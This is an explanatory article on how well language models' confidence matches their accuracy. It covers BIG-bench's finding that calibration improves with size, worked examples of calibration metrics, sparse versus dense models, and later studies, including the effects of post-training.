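# BIG-bench's finding that language models become better calibrated with size but stay imperfect

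## What calibration means and how it is measured

In 2022 the BIG-bench collaboration, a large group of researchers who had pooled test tasks for language models, reported in *Beyond the Imitation Game* that larger models' confidence on multiple-choice questions matched their accuracy better, though the match was still poor in absolute terms.

It was not obvious beforehand that calibration would improve with size. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) had found the opposite in image classifiers. Deeper and wider networks made fewer mistakes, but the gap between their confidence and their accuracy widened. Guo and colleagues argued that once a network classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident, and larger networks have more capacity to do so.

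Confidence here means the probability that a model attaches to its answer. In a calibrated model that probability works as a frequency: of all the answers with 70% confidence, 70% are correct, and the same holds at every other level. In symbols,

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

A claim that a model is calibrated covers many answers, so no single answer can confirm or refute it. Calibration also differs from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that assigns 0.7 confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time. That model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 30% of answers that are wrong. Conversely, a model that is right 95% of the time at a confidence of 0.8 is very accurate but underconfident.

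### Scoring a set of answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.9, and 40 of these are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.6, and 30 of these are right.

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, so a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The answers given with 0.6 confidence fall on this line. Those given with 0.9 confidence fall below it, at an accuracy of 0.8, which means the model is overconfident there.

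Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number. It sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, called bins, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

The sum runs over the bins. N is the number of answers, n_b the number in bin b, acc(b) the share of those that are right, and conf(b) their average confidence. In the example, half the answers have a gap of 0.1 and half have none, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. A lower ECE is better. Many papers report it as a percentage, here 5%.

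The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1 / N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Each right answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the total, and each wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The total is 40 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81 + 30 × 0.16 + 20 × 0.36 = 20.5. The average over the 100 answers is 0.205, and again lower is better.

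If every confidence is replaced with 0.7, ECE falls to 0 because 70 of the 100 answers are right, but the Brier score rises to 0.210. The scores move in opposite directions because the Brier score measures more than calibration. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) describes it as the sum of the squared calibration error and a "sharpness" term, which is smaller when the model separates likely from unlikely answers. These terms are 0.005 and 0.200 for the original model, and 0 and 0.210 for the constant model. The constant model removes a small calibration error but loses all information about which answers are more likely to be right. Lowering 0.9 to 0.8 and leaving 0.6 unchanged would have corrected the error and kept that information.

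AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which the constant model cannot do. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The example has 70 right and 30 wrong answers, which make 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 800 pairs the right answer has confidence 0.9 and the wrong one 0.6, and another 1,000 pairs are ties. AUROC is therefore (800 + 500) / 2,100, or about 0.62. The constant model scores exactly 0.5, the same as chance.

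| Confidence on the same 100 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 throughout | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |

AUROC depends only on the order of a model's confidences, so lowering a confidence from 0.9 to 0.8 does not change AUROC if the order stays the same. A model can therefore be excellent at ranking its answers even if its confidences don't match how often it is correct.

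### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. At each step it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so researchers can read its confidence from these probabilities without asking the model to state it. Post-training is any later training that turns a base model into an assistant. It often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model towards answers that people rate highly and tends to damage calibration.

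For multiple-choice questions, the simplest method calculates the model's confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, illustrates it with a school question about what the Earth's core mostly consists of: basalt, iron, magma or quartz. The prompt lists the four options as A to D and ends with "Answer:". The researcher looks up the probability of each letter as the next token and rescales the four probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose B, for iron, has probability 0.48, the other three letters have 0.12 in total, and the rest is spread over other tokens. The model's confidence in iron is then 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.8.

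The older alternative is the cloze format, which leaves the options out of the prompt and scores the full text of each one as a continuation of the question. As Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, set it out, the score of an option is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it:

score(option) = Σ log P(token_j | question, earlier tokens of the option)

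Exponentiating the scores and dividing each by their total gives a probability for every option relative to the others.

Cloze scores have several weaknesses as confidences. Every additional token lowers the sum, which favors short answers, so evaluators often divide the score by the answer's length. Qian and colleagues note that the result is no longer a true probability of the model. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) adds that the score combines how likely a text is as an answer with how likely it is as a piece of language. In Anthropic's study *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues point out that different wordings of one answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", compete for the same probability, so they would not expect calibrated confidence from a model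 that has not seen its options.

BIG-bench's default format falls between the two. The prompt lists the options without letters, and the model has to reproduce the full text of its choice. This matters for any claim about size because a change of format can help a large model and hurt a small one. Small base models often cannot handle lettered options, and Gu and colleagues kept the cloze format in their standard for those models.

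Much smaller details also change the result. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of how software splits a prompt into tokens, compares treating the space after "Answer:" as the end of the prompt with treating it as part of the answer letter's token. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 fields, attaching the space to the letter cut the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B, a base model from Meta, from 2.58% to 0.50%.

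Verbalized confidence is the model's written statement of how sure it is, as a percentage or in words. It is part of the generated text and may not agree with the token probabilities. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared the two kinds of confidence across five post-trained models and four question sets, holding each answer fixed. The stated confidences had an average AUROC of 0.702. Token probabilities scored 0.568 when the researchers measured them after the bare question, but 0.757 when they measured them after the prompt that had produced the answer. Which signal is better at identifying errors therefore depends on the text before the answer. A result about option probabilities, such as the BIG-bench trend, may not apply to what a chatbot says about its own certainty.

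Temperature is a number, T, that flattens or sharpens a trained model's probabilities by dividing the model's raw scores, or logits, before they become probabilities. With two options at 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 2 gives 0.75 and 0.25, while a temperature of 0.5 gives about 0.99 and 0.01. The most likely option stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Guo and colleagues chose T on held-out data and found that this one number corrected most of the miscalibration in their image classifiers. For a 110-layer network on a set of images in 100 classes, ECE fell from 16.5% to 1.3%.

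### What moves the ECE figure

The formula for ECE doesn't specify the bins, and the choice of bins can change the result. If 35 of the fifty answers at 0.6 in the worked example were right, the model would be underconfident by 0.1 on those answers and overconfident by 0.1 on the other fifty. With separate bins, ECE would be 0.1. With all 100 answers in one bin, the average confidence and the accuracy would both be 0.75, so ECE would be 0. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) warn of this cancellation within bins in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, binning can hide calibration error but never add to it. In their test on an image classifier, the usual 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, and finer bins showed that the real error was at least twice that.

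Bins can have equal width (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) or hold equal numbers of answers. When a model is confident, most of its answers fall into one or two of the equal-width bins, so the others are nearly empty and their accuracies are unreliable. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues used 10 bins with equal numbers of answers. Because binning varies, ECE figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

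Another choice is whether to score only the model's top answer or the probabilities of all the options. ECE normally uses only the top answer. Kadavath and colleagues report that this gives a larger error than using every option, probably because including the other options lowers the average gap. For example, if a model is overconfident by 0.1 in its top answer among four options, its probabilities for the other three must be too low by 0.1 in total. If all three are too low, the average gap over the four is only 0.05. Kadavath and colleagues plot all the options in their calibration charts but compute ECE from top answers. They note that the BIG-bench collaboration charted only top answers.

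Chance also raises ECE. Even a perfectly calibrated model may get 43 or 47 of 50 answers right at a confidence of 0.9, rather than exactly 45, and because ECE takes the absolute gap, misses in either direction add to the total instead of cancelling out. With the confidences of the worked example, 0.9 on fifty answers and 0.6 on fifty, a perfectly calibrated model would on average score an ECE of about 0.044, so the example's 0.05 is hardly evidence of miscalibration. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, confirmed the effect in simulations of perfectly calibrated image classifiers and found it weaker with equal-count bins. In a separate simulation, they needed more than 10,000 examples to detect a miscalibration of 2%, and with fewer than 500 they could reliably detect only errors above 10%.

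The inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers in a bin, according to *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (2021), so a hundred times as many questions would cut it to a tenth. On a test of MMLU's size, about 14,000 questions, a perfectly calibrated model would still have a measured calibration error between 0.5 and 1 percentage point. The 0.50% for Llama 3.1 8B is in that range.

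The inflation also depends on accuracy, which complicates comparisons between model sizes. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) derives, for a version of ECE with squared gaps, that the inflation falls as accuracy rises above 50%. Larger models are usually more accurate, so on a small test part of an apparent improvement in calibration could come from the estimator. Below 50%, the inflation rises with accuracy, which would make the larger model look worse calibrated than it is.

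## What BIG-bench found about size and sparse models

BIG-bench contains 204 tasks put together by 450 authors from 132 institutions. *Artificial Scientific Discovery*, a doctoral thesis by one of those authors (Norelli, 2023), describes the aim as challenging language models with problems thought to be beyond their abilities at the time. The subjects include linguistics, childhood development, mathematics, common-sense reasoning, biology, physics, social bias and software development. Norelli's own task is to choose which of five sentences fits rows of colored shapes, shown as emojis. Human raters attempted 24 of the tasks.

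The collaboration tested OpenAI's GPT models and Google's dense and sparse models. Dense models use all their parameters on every token, while sparse models use only some of them. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) analyzed the benchmark's records and listed sizes of 125 million to 175 billion parameters for the GPT-3 models, 2 million to 137 billion for Google's dense models, and 51 million to 46 billion for its sparse models. This account of the calibration results relies on later works that report them, chiefly a review of sparse models that reprints the original chart.

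### The measurement

The calibration test covered the multiple-choice tasks, and the collaboration computed ECE from each model's top answers.

Kadavath and colleagues reprint the default prompt with a question about the first president of the United States. Three lines follow, each with "choice:" and a name (Barack Obama, George Washington or Michael Jackson), and the last line is "Answer:". The model has to write out the whole name, so the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

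Suppose a question lists three names as options, and each part of a name is one token. If a model gives "George" a probability of 0.6 and then "Washington" 0.95, the full name gets 0.57. If the other two names get 0.20 and 0.10, rescaling the three gives a confidence of 0.57 / 0.87, or about 0.66. This number depends on how the model predicts every token of every option, as well as on what it has learned about presidents. Larger models could therefore appear better calibrated in this format partly because they are better at repeating a listed option. Results from one prompt don't show whether the trend would hold with another.

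### How a sparse model works

A Transformer, the standard design for language models, passes each token through a stack of layers. Some of these are feed-forward networks, which process each token separately. In a dense model, all tokens go through the same feed-forward network at a given layer. A sparse model has several such networks, called experts, at a given layer, and a small router selects which of them process each token.

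BIG-bench's sparse models followed a design that Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) introduced in *Switch Transformers*. The router multiplies the token's internal representation, x, by a matrix of learned weights, W. This gives one score per expert, h(x) = W · x, and the router turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i(x) = exp(h_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(h_j(x))

The token goes to the expert with the highest probability. The output of the layer is that expert's output, E_i(x), multiplied by the probability:

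y = p_i(x) × E_i(x)

With four experts and scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the probabilities are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Only the first expert processes the token. Multiplying its output by 0.64 makes it possible to train the router, because the probability changes smoothly with the router's weights even though the choice of expert is all-or-nothing. Earlier designs sent each token to at least two experts, on the theory that a router could not learn without comparing them. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer found that a router could learn while sending each token to only one.

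A router could also overload a few experts and leave the rest idle, so training includes a small penalty for uneven use. Each expert also has a fixed capacity, and tokens that arrive when it is full skip the layer. In the Switch experiments, this typically happened to fewer than 1% of tokens.

Adding experts raises the number of parameters but hardly changes the compute per token. For example, a dense model might have 1 billion parameters, 600 million of them in feed-forward layers. Replacing every other feed-forward layer with 16 experts of the same size turns the 300 million parameters in those layers into 4.8 billion and raises the model's total to 5.5 billion. Each token still passes through only about 1 billion parameters, so the floating-point operations (FLOPs) per token stay about the same. A sparse model therefore has two sizes, its total parameter count and the number of parameters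 each token uses, and a comparison with a dense model can come out differently depending on which one researchers hold equal.

### The size trend and the tenfold gap

*A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (Fedus, Dean and Zoph, 2022) reproduces BIG-bench's calibration chart, which shows that expected calibration error (ECE) falls as both dense and sparse models grow. The sparse models are about as well calibrated as dense models that use ten times as many FLOPs.

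Norelli's milder summary describes performance as surprisingly consistent across architectures, with "some advantages" for sparse models. Readers of this summary could miss that, at equal compute, the sparse models were clearly better calibrated than the dense ones.

The reported factor for task performance was smaller. On 161 tasks made up of fixed lists of questions, Fedus, Dean and Zoph report a "2×" improvement of sparse models over dense models with the same compute, but they don't define this factor. If it means that a dense model needed twice the compute to reach the same score, then sparsity helped calibration far more than it helped models find the right answer. If it means that scores doubled, it can't be compared with the factor for calibration.

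Ye and colleagues describe the training pipelines of Google's dense and sparse model families as similar, so comparing the two is cleaner than comparing different companies' models. They also warn that parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale, which should include training compute and the amount of training text. Differences in these may partly explain why calibration improves with size.

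A trend over many tasks can also hide differences between them. According to Norelli, performance improved gradually on tasks that draw on knowledge or memorization, but jumped at particular model sizes on tasks with several steps. When accuracy on a task jumps, models stay calibrated on that task only if their confidence jumps too.

The factor of ten could also be checked only over a limited range. The largest dense Google model had 137 billion parameters, so a dense model with ten times the compute was available only for sparse models that used no more compute per token than a dense model of about 14 billion parameters. The advantage may shrink for larger models. The review describes a scaling study by Clark and colleagues (2022) in which sparsity improved text prediction less as models grew. If that trend continued, the benefit would disappear at the compute of a dense model with about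 900 billion parameters, although that estimate came from models trained on relatively little text.

### Possible reasons for the sparse advantage

BIG-bench's chart does not show why sparse models were better calibrated. Possible reasons are that at equal compute they have more parameters than dense models, they predict text better, and they have a router.

Factual recall in sparse models seems to depend more on total parameters than on the parameters active on each token. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) fitted the recall of 52 dense and 41 sparse models to their size. Among the sparse models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation and active parameters explained 41%. A sparse model recalled facts about as well as a dense model with the same total, or slightly better. If calibration followed the same pattern, sparse models would be far better calibrated than dense models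 at equal compute, and about equally calibrated at the same total size. The study did not test this because it measured recall, not confidence.

The router is a less likely explanation on its own, because sparse image models showed the opposite result. *Sparse MoEs meet Efficient Ensembles* (Allingham, Wenzel and colleagues, 2021) compared dense and sparse image classifiers and found that the dense ones consistently had lower ECE. In one comparison on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the sparse model used about a fifth more compute and made fewer mistakes (16.8% against 18.7%), but its ECE was higher (0.033 against 0.022). ECE also showed no consistent trend with size. These classifiers were fine-tuned on labeled images and had experts only in their last few layers, so the result may not carry over to language models. It does show that adding experts doesn't always improve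 calibration.

No later study appears to have compared the calibration of dense and sparse language models at equal compute. The closest is *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), which includes Mixtral-8x7B, a sparse model that takes about as much compute to run as a dense model with 12.9 billion parameters. The study measured how many answer options a model has to keep so that the right one is among them at a chosen rate. Averaged over five tasks, Mixtral needed 2.03 options and the dense Llama-2-13B needed 2.56, but Mixtral was also much more accurate, at 74% against 60%. Qwen-14B, a dense model with the same accuracy as Mixtral, needed only slightly more options than Mixtral, at 2.17.

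This measure also differs from calibration. The method sets its cutoff using separate questions with known answers, so it can reach the chosen rate even when a model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared the calibration of two models of similar total size from Alibaba's Qwen3 series. The sparse model has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion per token, while the dense model uses all of its 32 billion. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, the sparse model had lower ECE and higher AUROC.

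That agrees in direction with BIG-bench, and total parameter count can't explain it, since the two totals are nearly equal. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models and measures confidence differently. A separate model read each answer and judged its confidence from hedging words such as "probably", whereas BIG-bench used the probabilities of the options. Tao and colleagues call for more comparisons before anyone concludes that sparse models have an advantage.

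BIG-bench's Google models were base models, so the tenfold gap may not persist after post-training. Fedus, Dean and Zoph report that a sparse model with 1.6 trillion parameters learned about four times faster than dense models during its initial training, but did worse than them after fine-tuning on reasoning-heavy language tasks. They don't report how fine-tuning affected its calibration.

### "Poor in absolute terms"

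Norelli reports that performance and calibration both improved with scale but remained "poor in absolute terms". Hypothetically, expected calibration error could halve from 0.30 to 0.15, but the model's confidence would still differ from its accuracy by 15 percentage points on average.

Hard tasks do not make miscalibration unavoidable. On Norelli's emoji task, random guessing scores 20%. PaLM, a dense Google model with 540 billion parameters, scored 21.9%, while human raters averaged 36.8% and the best of them scored 100%. A model that cannot do this task could still be perfectly calibrated by giving each of the five sentences a probability of 20%. Its top answer always gets at least 20%, so a model at chance level can only be miscalibrated by being overconfident.

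The choice of prompt is a more plausible explanation for the models' imperfect calibration. Kadavath and colleagues expected good calibration to be easier when each answer option is a single token, such as a letter, and tested this on BIG-bench tasks the same year.

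## The same tasks with lettered answers, and later tests of the size trend

In July 2022 Kadavath and colleagues reported results on all of BIG-bench's multiple-choice tasks for four of Anthropic's base models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. They left out smaller models because those did poorly on many of the tests.

### Letters instead of full answers

An invented question shows the difference between the formats. In BIG-bench's default format it looks like this:

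```
Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
choice: Venus
choice: Mercury
choice: Mars
Answer:
```

Kadavath and colleagues put a letter before each option:

```
Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
Choices:
(A) Venus
(B) Mercury
(C) Mars
Answer:
```

The model has to write "Mercury" with the default prompt but only "(B)" with the lettered one. Its confidence with the lettered prompt is the probability of "(B)" relative to the other two labels, so an option's length and wording no longer directly affect its score.

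When the answer options were lettered, ECE fell as the models grew in almost all cases. It also fell when the prompt included five solved examples from the same task. The largest models were well calibrated on BIG-bench, on LogiQA, a set of logic questions that were hard for the models, and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

### Why the two papers sound opposed

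Both papers found that calibration improves with size, but BIG-bench's summary describes it as poor in absolute terms, while Anthropic's describes the largest models as well calibrated.

The prompt is part of the reason. Kadavath and colleagues found that their own models were worse calibrated with BIG-bench's default format than with lettered options. But the two papers also tested different models. Kadavath and colleagues used Anthropic models trained on 850 billion tokens of text, while the BIG-bench collaboration used models from OpenAI and Google. Kadavath and colleagues didn't run the OpenAI and Google models on the same tasks with lettered options, which would be needed to separate the two effects, so nobody knows how much of the gap each difference explains.

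The charts also make the contrast look larger, because Anthropic's charts include every option and BIG-bench's include only the top answer. Most options are wrong, and a good model gives many of them a probability near zero, which puts many points close to the diagonal. This doesn't affect the ECE figures, which both papers calculate from top answers.

Finally, "poor" and "well calibrated" have no agreed thresholds. Two groups could look at the same ECE and describe it differently.

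### Limits of Anthropic's result

A model can do well on lettered questions by comparing the options, without judging whether any of them is true. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above". Accuracy on MMLU dropped sharply, and calibration on the replaced option became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and 20 solved examples in the prompt did not fix this. The change makes some questions ambiguous, but the researchers judged that it works for the vast majority of MMLU questions.

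They also turned the BIG-bench questions into true/false questions, each with one proposed answer, either the right one or a randomly chosen wrong one. The largest model was well calibrated over most of the range, but when it gave "true" a probability close to 0 or 1, it was wrong more often than that probability implied.

Models had more difficulty judging their own answers. Without examples in the prompt, the probability they assigned to "true" was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples it became reasonably well calibrated, and larger models were better at this in almost all cases. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers are difficult to judge because the model already rates them as plausible.

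Another experiment trained models to predict, from the question alone, how likely they were to answer it correctly. After training on trivia questions, larger models were better calibrated on new trivia questions. On arithmetic, programming and other unfamiliar tasks, calibration was often poor, mostly because the models underestimated their chances of answering correctly.

Kadavath and colleagues also compared BIG-bench tasks with each other and found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and ECE. This is consistent with the size trend, because accuracy and calibration can both improve as models grow without being correlated across tasks. For example, a small model might get 30% of a hard task right with an average confidence of 50%, and 70% of an easy task right with an average confidence of 90%. A larger model might get 40% and 80% right with average confidences of 45% and 85%. The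 larger model is more accurate on both tasks, and the gap between its confidence and accuracy is 5 percentage points instead of 20. But for each model, the gap is the same on the hard task as on the easy one.

Noise could also hide a real correlation. Some BIG-bench tasks have far fewer questions than others, and ECE is unreliable on small samples.

### Later tests with lettered questions

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the closest later test of the size trend, supports it. The paper used Pythia, a family of eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight were trained on the same text in the same order, so differences in training text cannot explain a trend among them.

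On lettered MMLU questions, all the Pythia models were only slightly more accurate than random guessing, which scores 25%. Their calibration still improved with size. ECE fell steadily because the larger models were less confident in their guesses. For example, a model that is right 25% of the time with an average confidence of 45% has an ECE of at least 0.20. If its average confidence drops to 30% and its accuracy stays the same, its ECE can be as low as 0.05.

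Longer training had a similar effect. In a Pythia model with about 1.4 billion parameters, ECE on MMLU fell over most of training while accuracy barely changed. ECE rose again at the last checkpoint, which Zhu and colleagues think may be a sign of overfitting.

The trend was stronger in some tests than in others. ECE also fell steadily with size in the OPT, LLaMA-2 and FLAN-T5 families, but not always in the original LLaMA family. When the Pythia models predicted the next token of ordinary text, ECE was below 0.1 at every size, and size made little difference. Size mattered more when the next token began the name of a person, place or other entity, which tests factual knowledge.

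The trend is harder to see among recent base models. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families on lettered MMLU questions. They computed ECE over all four options, which tends to give a lower value than computing it over only the top answer.

| Base model | Accuracy | ECE (all options) |
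|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 0.066 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 0.057 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 0.043 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 0.040 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 0.062 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 0.103 |

The larger model was always much more accurate, but its ECE was only slightly lower in two families and clearly higher in the third. All six accuracies are multiples of 1/285, which suggests that the test used only 285 questions, or five from each MMLU subject. In a sample that small, the ECE differences for Llama and Qwen could easily be due to chance. The trend may also flatten once models are fairly well calibrated, because little error is left to remove.

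*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives weak evidence against the trend of better calibration with size. It compares three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on 1,436 hard questions from MMLU-Pro. The researchers kept only questions on which the models agreed, so all three had the same accuracy, 54.3%. The Brier score still rose with size, so the larger models' confidence fitted the same results less well. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the selection removed every question that a larger model got right and a smaller one got wrong.

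### When the model writes its own answer

Multiple-choice tests give the model a short list to choose from. Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023), in *LITCAB*, tested calibration on eight tasks without such a list. Their measure of confidence is the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's L tokens:

confidence = (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_L)^(1/L)

If "George" has a probability of 0.6 and "Washington" then has 0.95, the confidence is the square root of their product (0.57), or about 0.75. Unlike the product, this confidence does not automatically shrink as answers get longer.

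For short answers and single sentences, GPT-4 judged whether the answer meant the same as a reference answer. For biographies and encyclopedia-style paragraphs, GPT-3.5 split the text into separate claims. Each claim got its own confidence, and GPT-4 checked the claim against passages from Wikipedia. Another task had the model list several answers to one question.

Liu and colleagues concluded that larger models in the same family are generally better calibrated on short answers, but not necessarily on longer ones. Averages of their results for the LLaMA base models show the pattern:

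| Average ECE | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers (3 tasks) | 0.136 | 0.124 | 0.109 |
| Sentences (2 tasks) | 0.114 | 0.118 | 0.126 |
| Paragraphs and lists (3 tasks) | 0.167 | 0.181 | 0.179 |

Even the trend for short answers is uneven. From 7B to 30B, ECE fell from 0.137 to 0.052 on TriviaQA but rose from 0.144 to 0.169 on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. The researchers stored the 30B model's weights at lower precision to fit it on one processor, so size was not the only difference between the models.

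Across families, the smallest model, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), was the best calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.056 on short answers. It was also usually wrong. On Natural Questions, only 6% of the more confident half of its answers were right. Its low confidence matched its low accuracy, so it was well calibrated but not very useful.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found no size trend with another measure, semantic calibration. They asked a model the same question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, so if 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, its confidence is 0.7. That group's answer is taken as the model's final answer and marked right or wrong.

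The researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions. They asked the models to answer with a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for math, step-by-step reasoning. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE, which avoids sharp boundaries between bins.

When base models answered without step-by-step reasoning, nearly all of them were well calibrated, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. One exception was a model with 0.5 billion parameters, which had a high calibration error when it answered grade-school math problems in full sentences. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy.

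Step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident on math. On grade-school problems, the most common answer among 50 samples was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the samples gave it. For example, if 30 of the 50 samples give the right answer to every problem, confidence is 60% while accuracy is 100%.

Reasoning does not always have this effect. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar kind of agreement between long answers to science and math questions and found it well calibrated. The study tested post-trained models rather than base models, and on multiple-choice questions it had the model judge each option separately, so the two results are not directly comparable.

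Nakkiran and colleagues note that earlier work found a size trend on multiple-choice questions, with confidence taken from the next token. The findings are compatible because the two tests require different abilities. To be calibrated on lettered questions, a model has to connect each letter with its option and spread its probability accordingly. Small base models often struggle with this format. In an open-ended test, a small model that doesn't know the answer can give many different ones, and its confidence will be low. Part of the size trend on multiple-choice questions may therefore come from larger models handling the format better. No study has tested this by measuring both kinds of confidence on the same models and questions.

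The disagreement with Liu and colleagues is more direct, since both studies tested base models on short answers to TriviaQA questions. Here too the measures differ, because Liu and colleagues scored only the wording the model produced, while Nakkiran and colleagues combined all wordings with the same meaning. If a model strongly favors one answer but spreads its probability over several wordings, the first method may give it a low score and the second a high one. Liu and colleagues' trend also rests on few models and reverses on one of three tasks, so it is weak evidence against Nakkiran and colleagues' much larger study.

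*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) tests calibration on longer text. It compares a base model's average uncertainty about each token it writes with its average loss when predicting real text. The two are equal for a calibrated model. The gap between them shrank predictably with size, but very slowly. With a scaling exponent of −0.10, a model ten times as large would have a gap only about 21% smaller, and cutting the gap to a tenth would take a ten-billionfold increase in scale.

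### Confidence stated as a number

Verbalized confidence can show a size trend for a different reason. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (August 2026), Shen tested eleven post-trained models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Each model gave an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from TruthfulQA and from ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. Shen first shuffled the TruthfulQA options, because the right answer was always listed first and a model that always chose "A" would have scored 100%.

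ECE fell with size in all three model families, with one small exception. The results for Qwen2.5 include it:

| Qwen2.5 model | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 22.4% | 0.631 |
| 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 42.9% | 0.412 |
| 3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 59.0% | 0.389 |
| 7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 69.2% | 0.211 |
| 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 78.5% | 0.129 |

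The models' stated confidence hardly changed with size, and its median was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both sets of questions. ECE fell because accuracy rose towards the stated confidence. A model whose stated confidence is always 90% has an ECE of 0.56 if it is right 34% of the time and 0.02 if it is right 92% of the time. Its ECE rises again on harder questions, as it did for the 14B model on TruthfulQA.

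This does not conflict with the Pythia result, where accuracy barely changed and confidence fell towards it. The Pythia test used base models' probabilities, while Shen used confidence numbers that post-trained models wrote. But Shen's result does mean that a falling ECE alone cannot show that larger models are better at recognizing their own mistakes. Gemma 3 12B, for example, answered 89.2% of the ARC questions correctly and had a low ECE of 0.068, but its AUROC was 0.509, so its stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

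## What happens to calibration after post-training

Most of the evidence for the size trend comes from base models, but most people use post-trained ones. In a quick experiment in 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that an assistant Anthropic had made from one of its base models with RLHF was badly miscalibrated. This did not surprise them, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on the outputs that earn the most reward.

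A temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the miscalibration on three evaluations. Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. Dividing the logits by 2.5 is the same as raising each probability to the power of 1/2.5, or 0.4, and rescaling. The powers are about 0.959, 0.345 and 0.246, and dividing them by their total gives 0.62, 0.22 and 0.16, so the model becomes less confident in the first option.

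The success of a single temperature suggests that RLHF had mostly sharpened the base model's probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might do damage that temperature cannot undo. For example, a base model might be 60% sure of one yes/no answer and 90% sure of another. If training pushes both to 99%, any temperature will give the two answers equal confidence.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows a similar loss of calibration in a more capable model. On a subset of MMLU, GPT-4's confidence in each option closely matched how often that option was right before post-training, but matched it much less closely afterwards. Lost knowledge is an unlikely cause, because both versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried.

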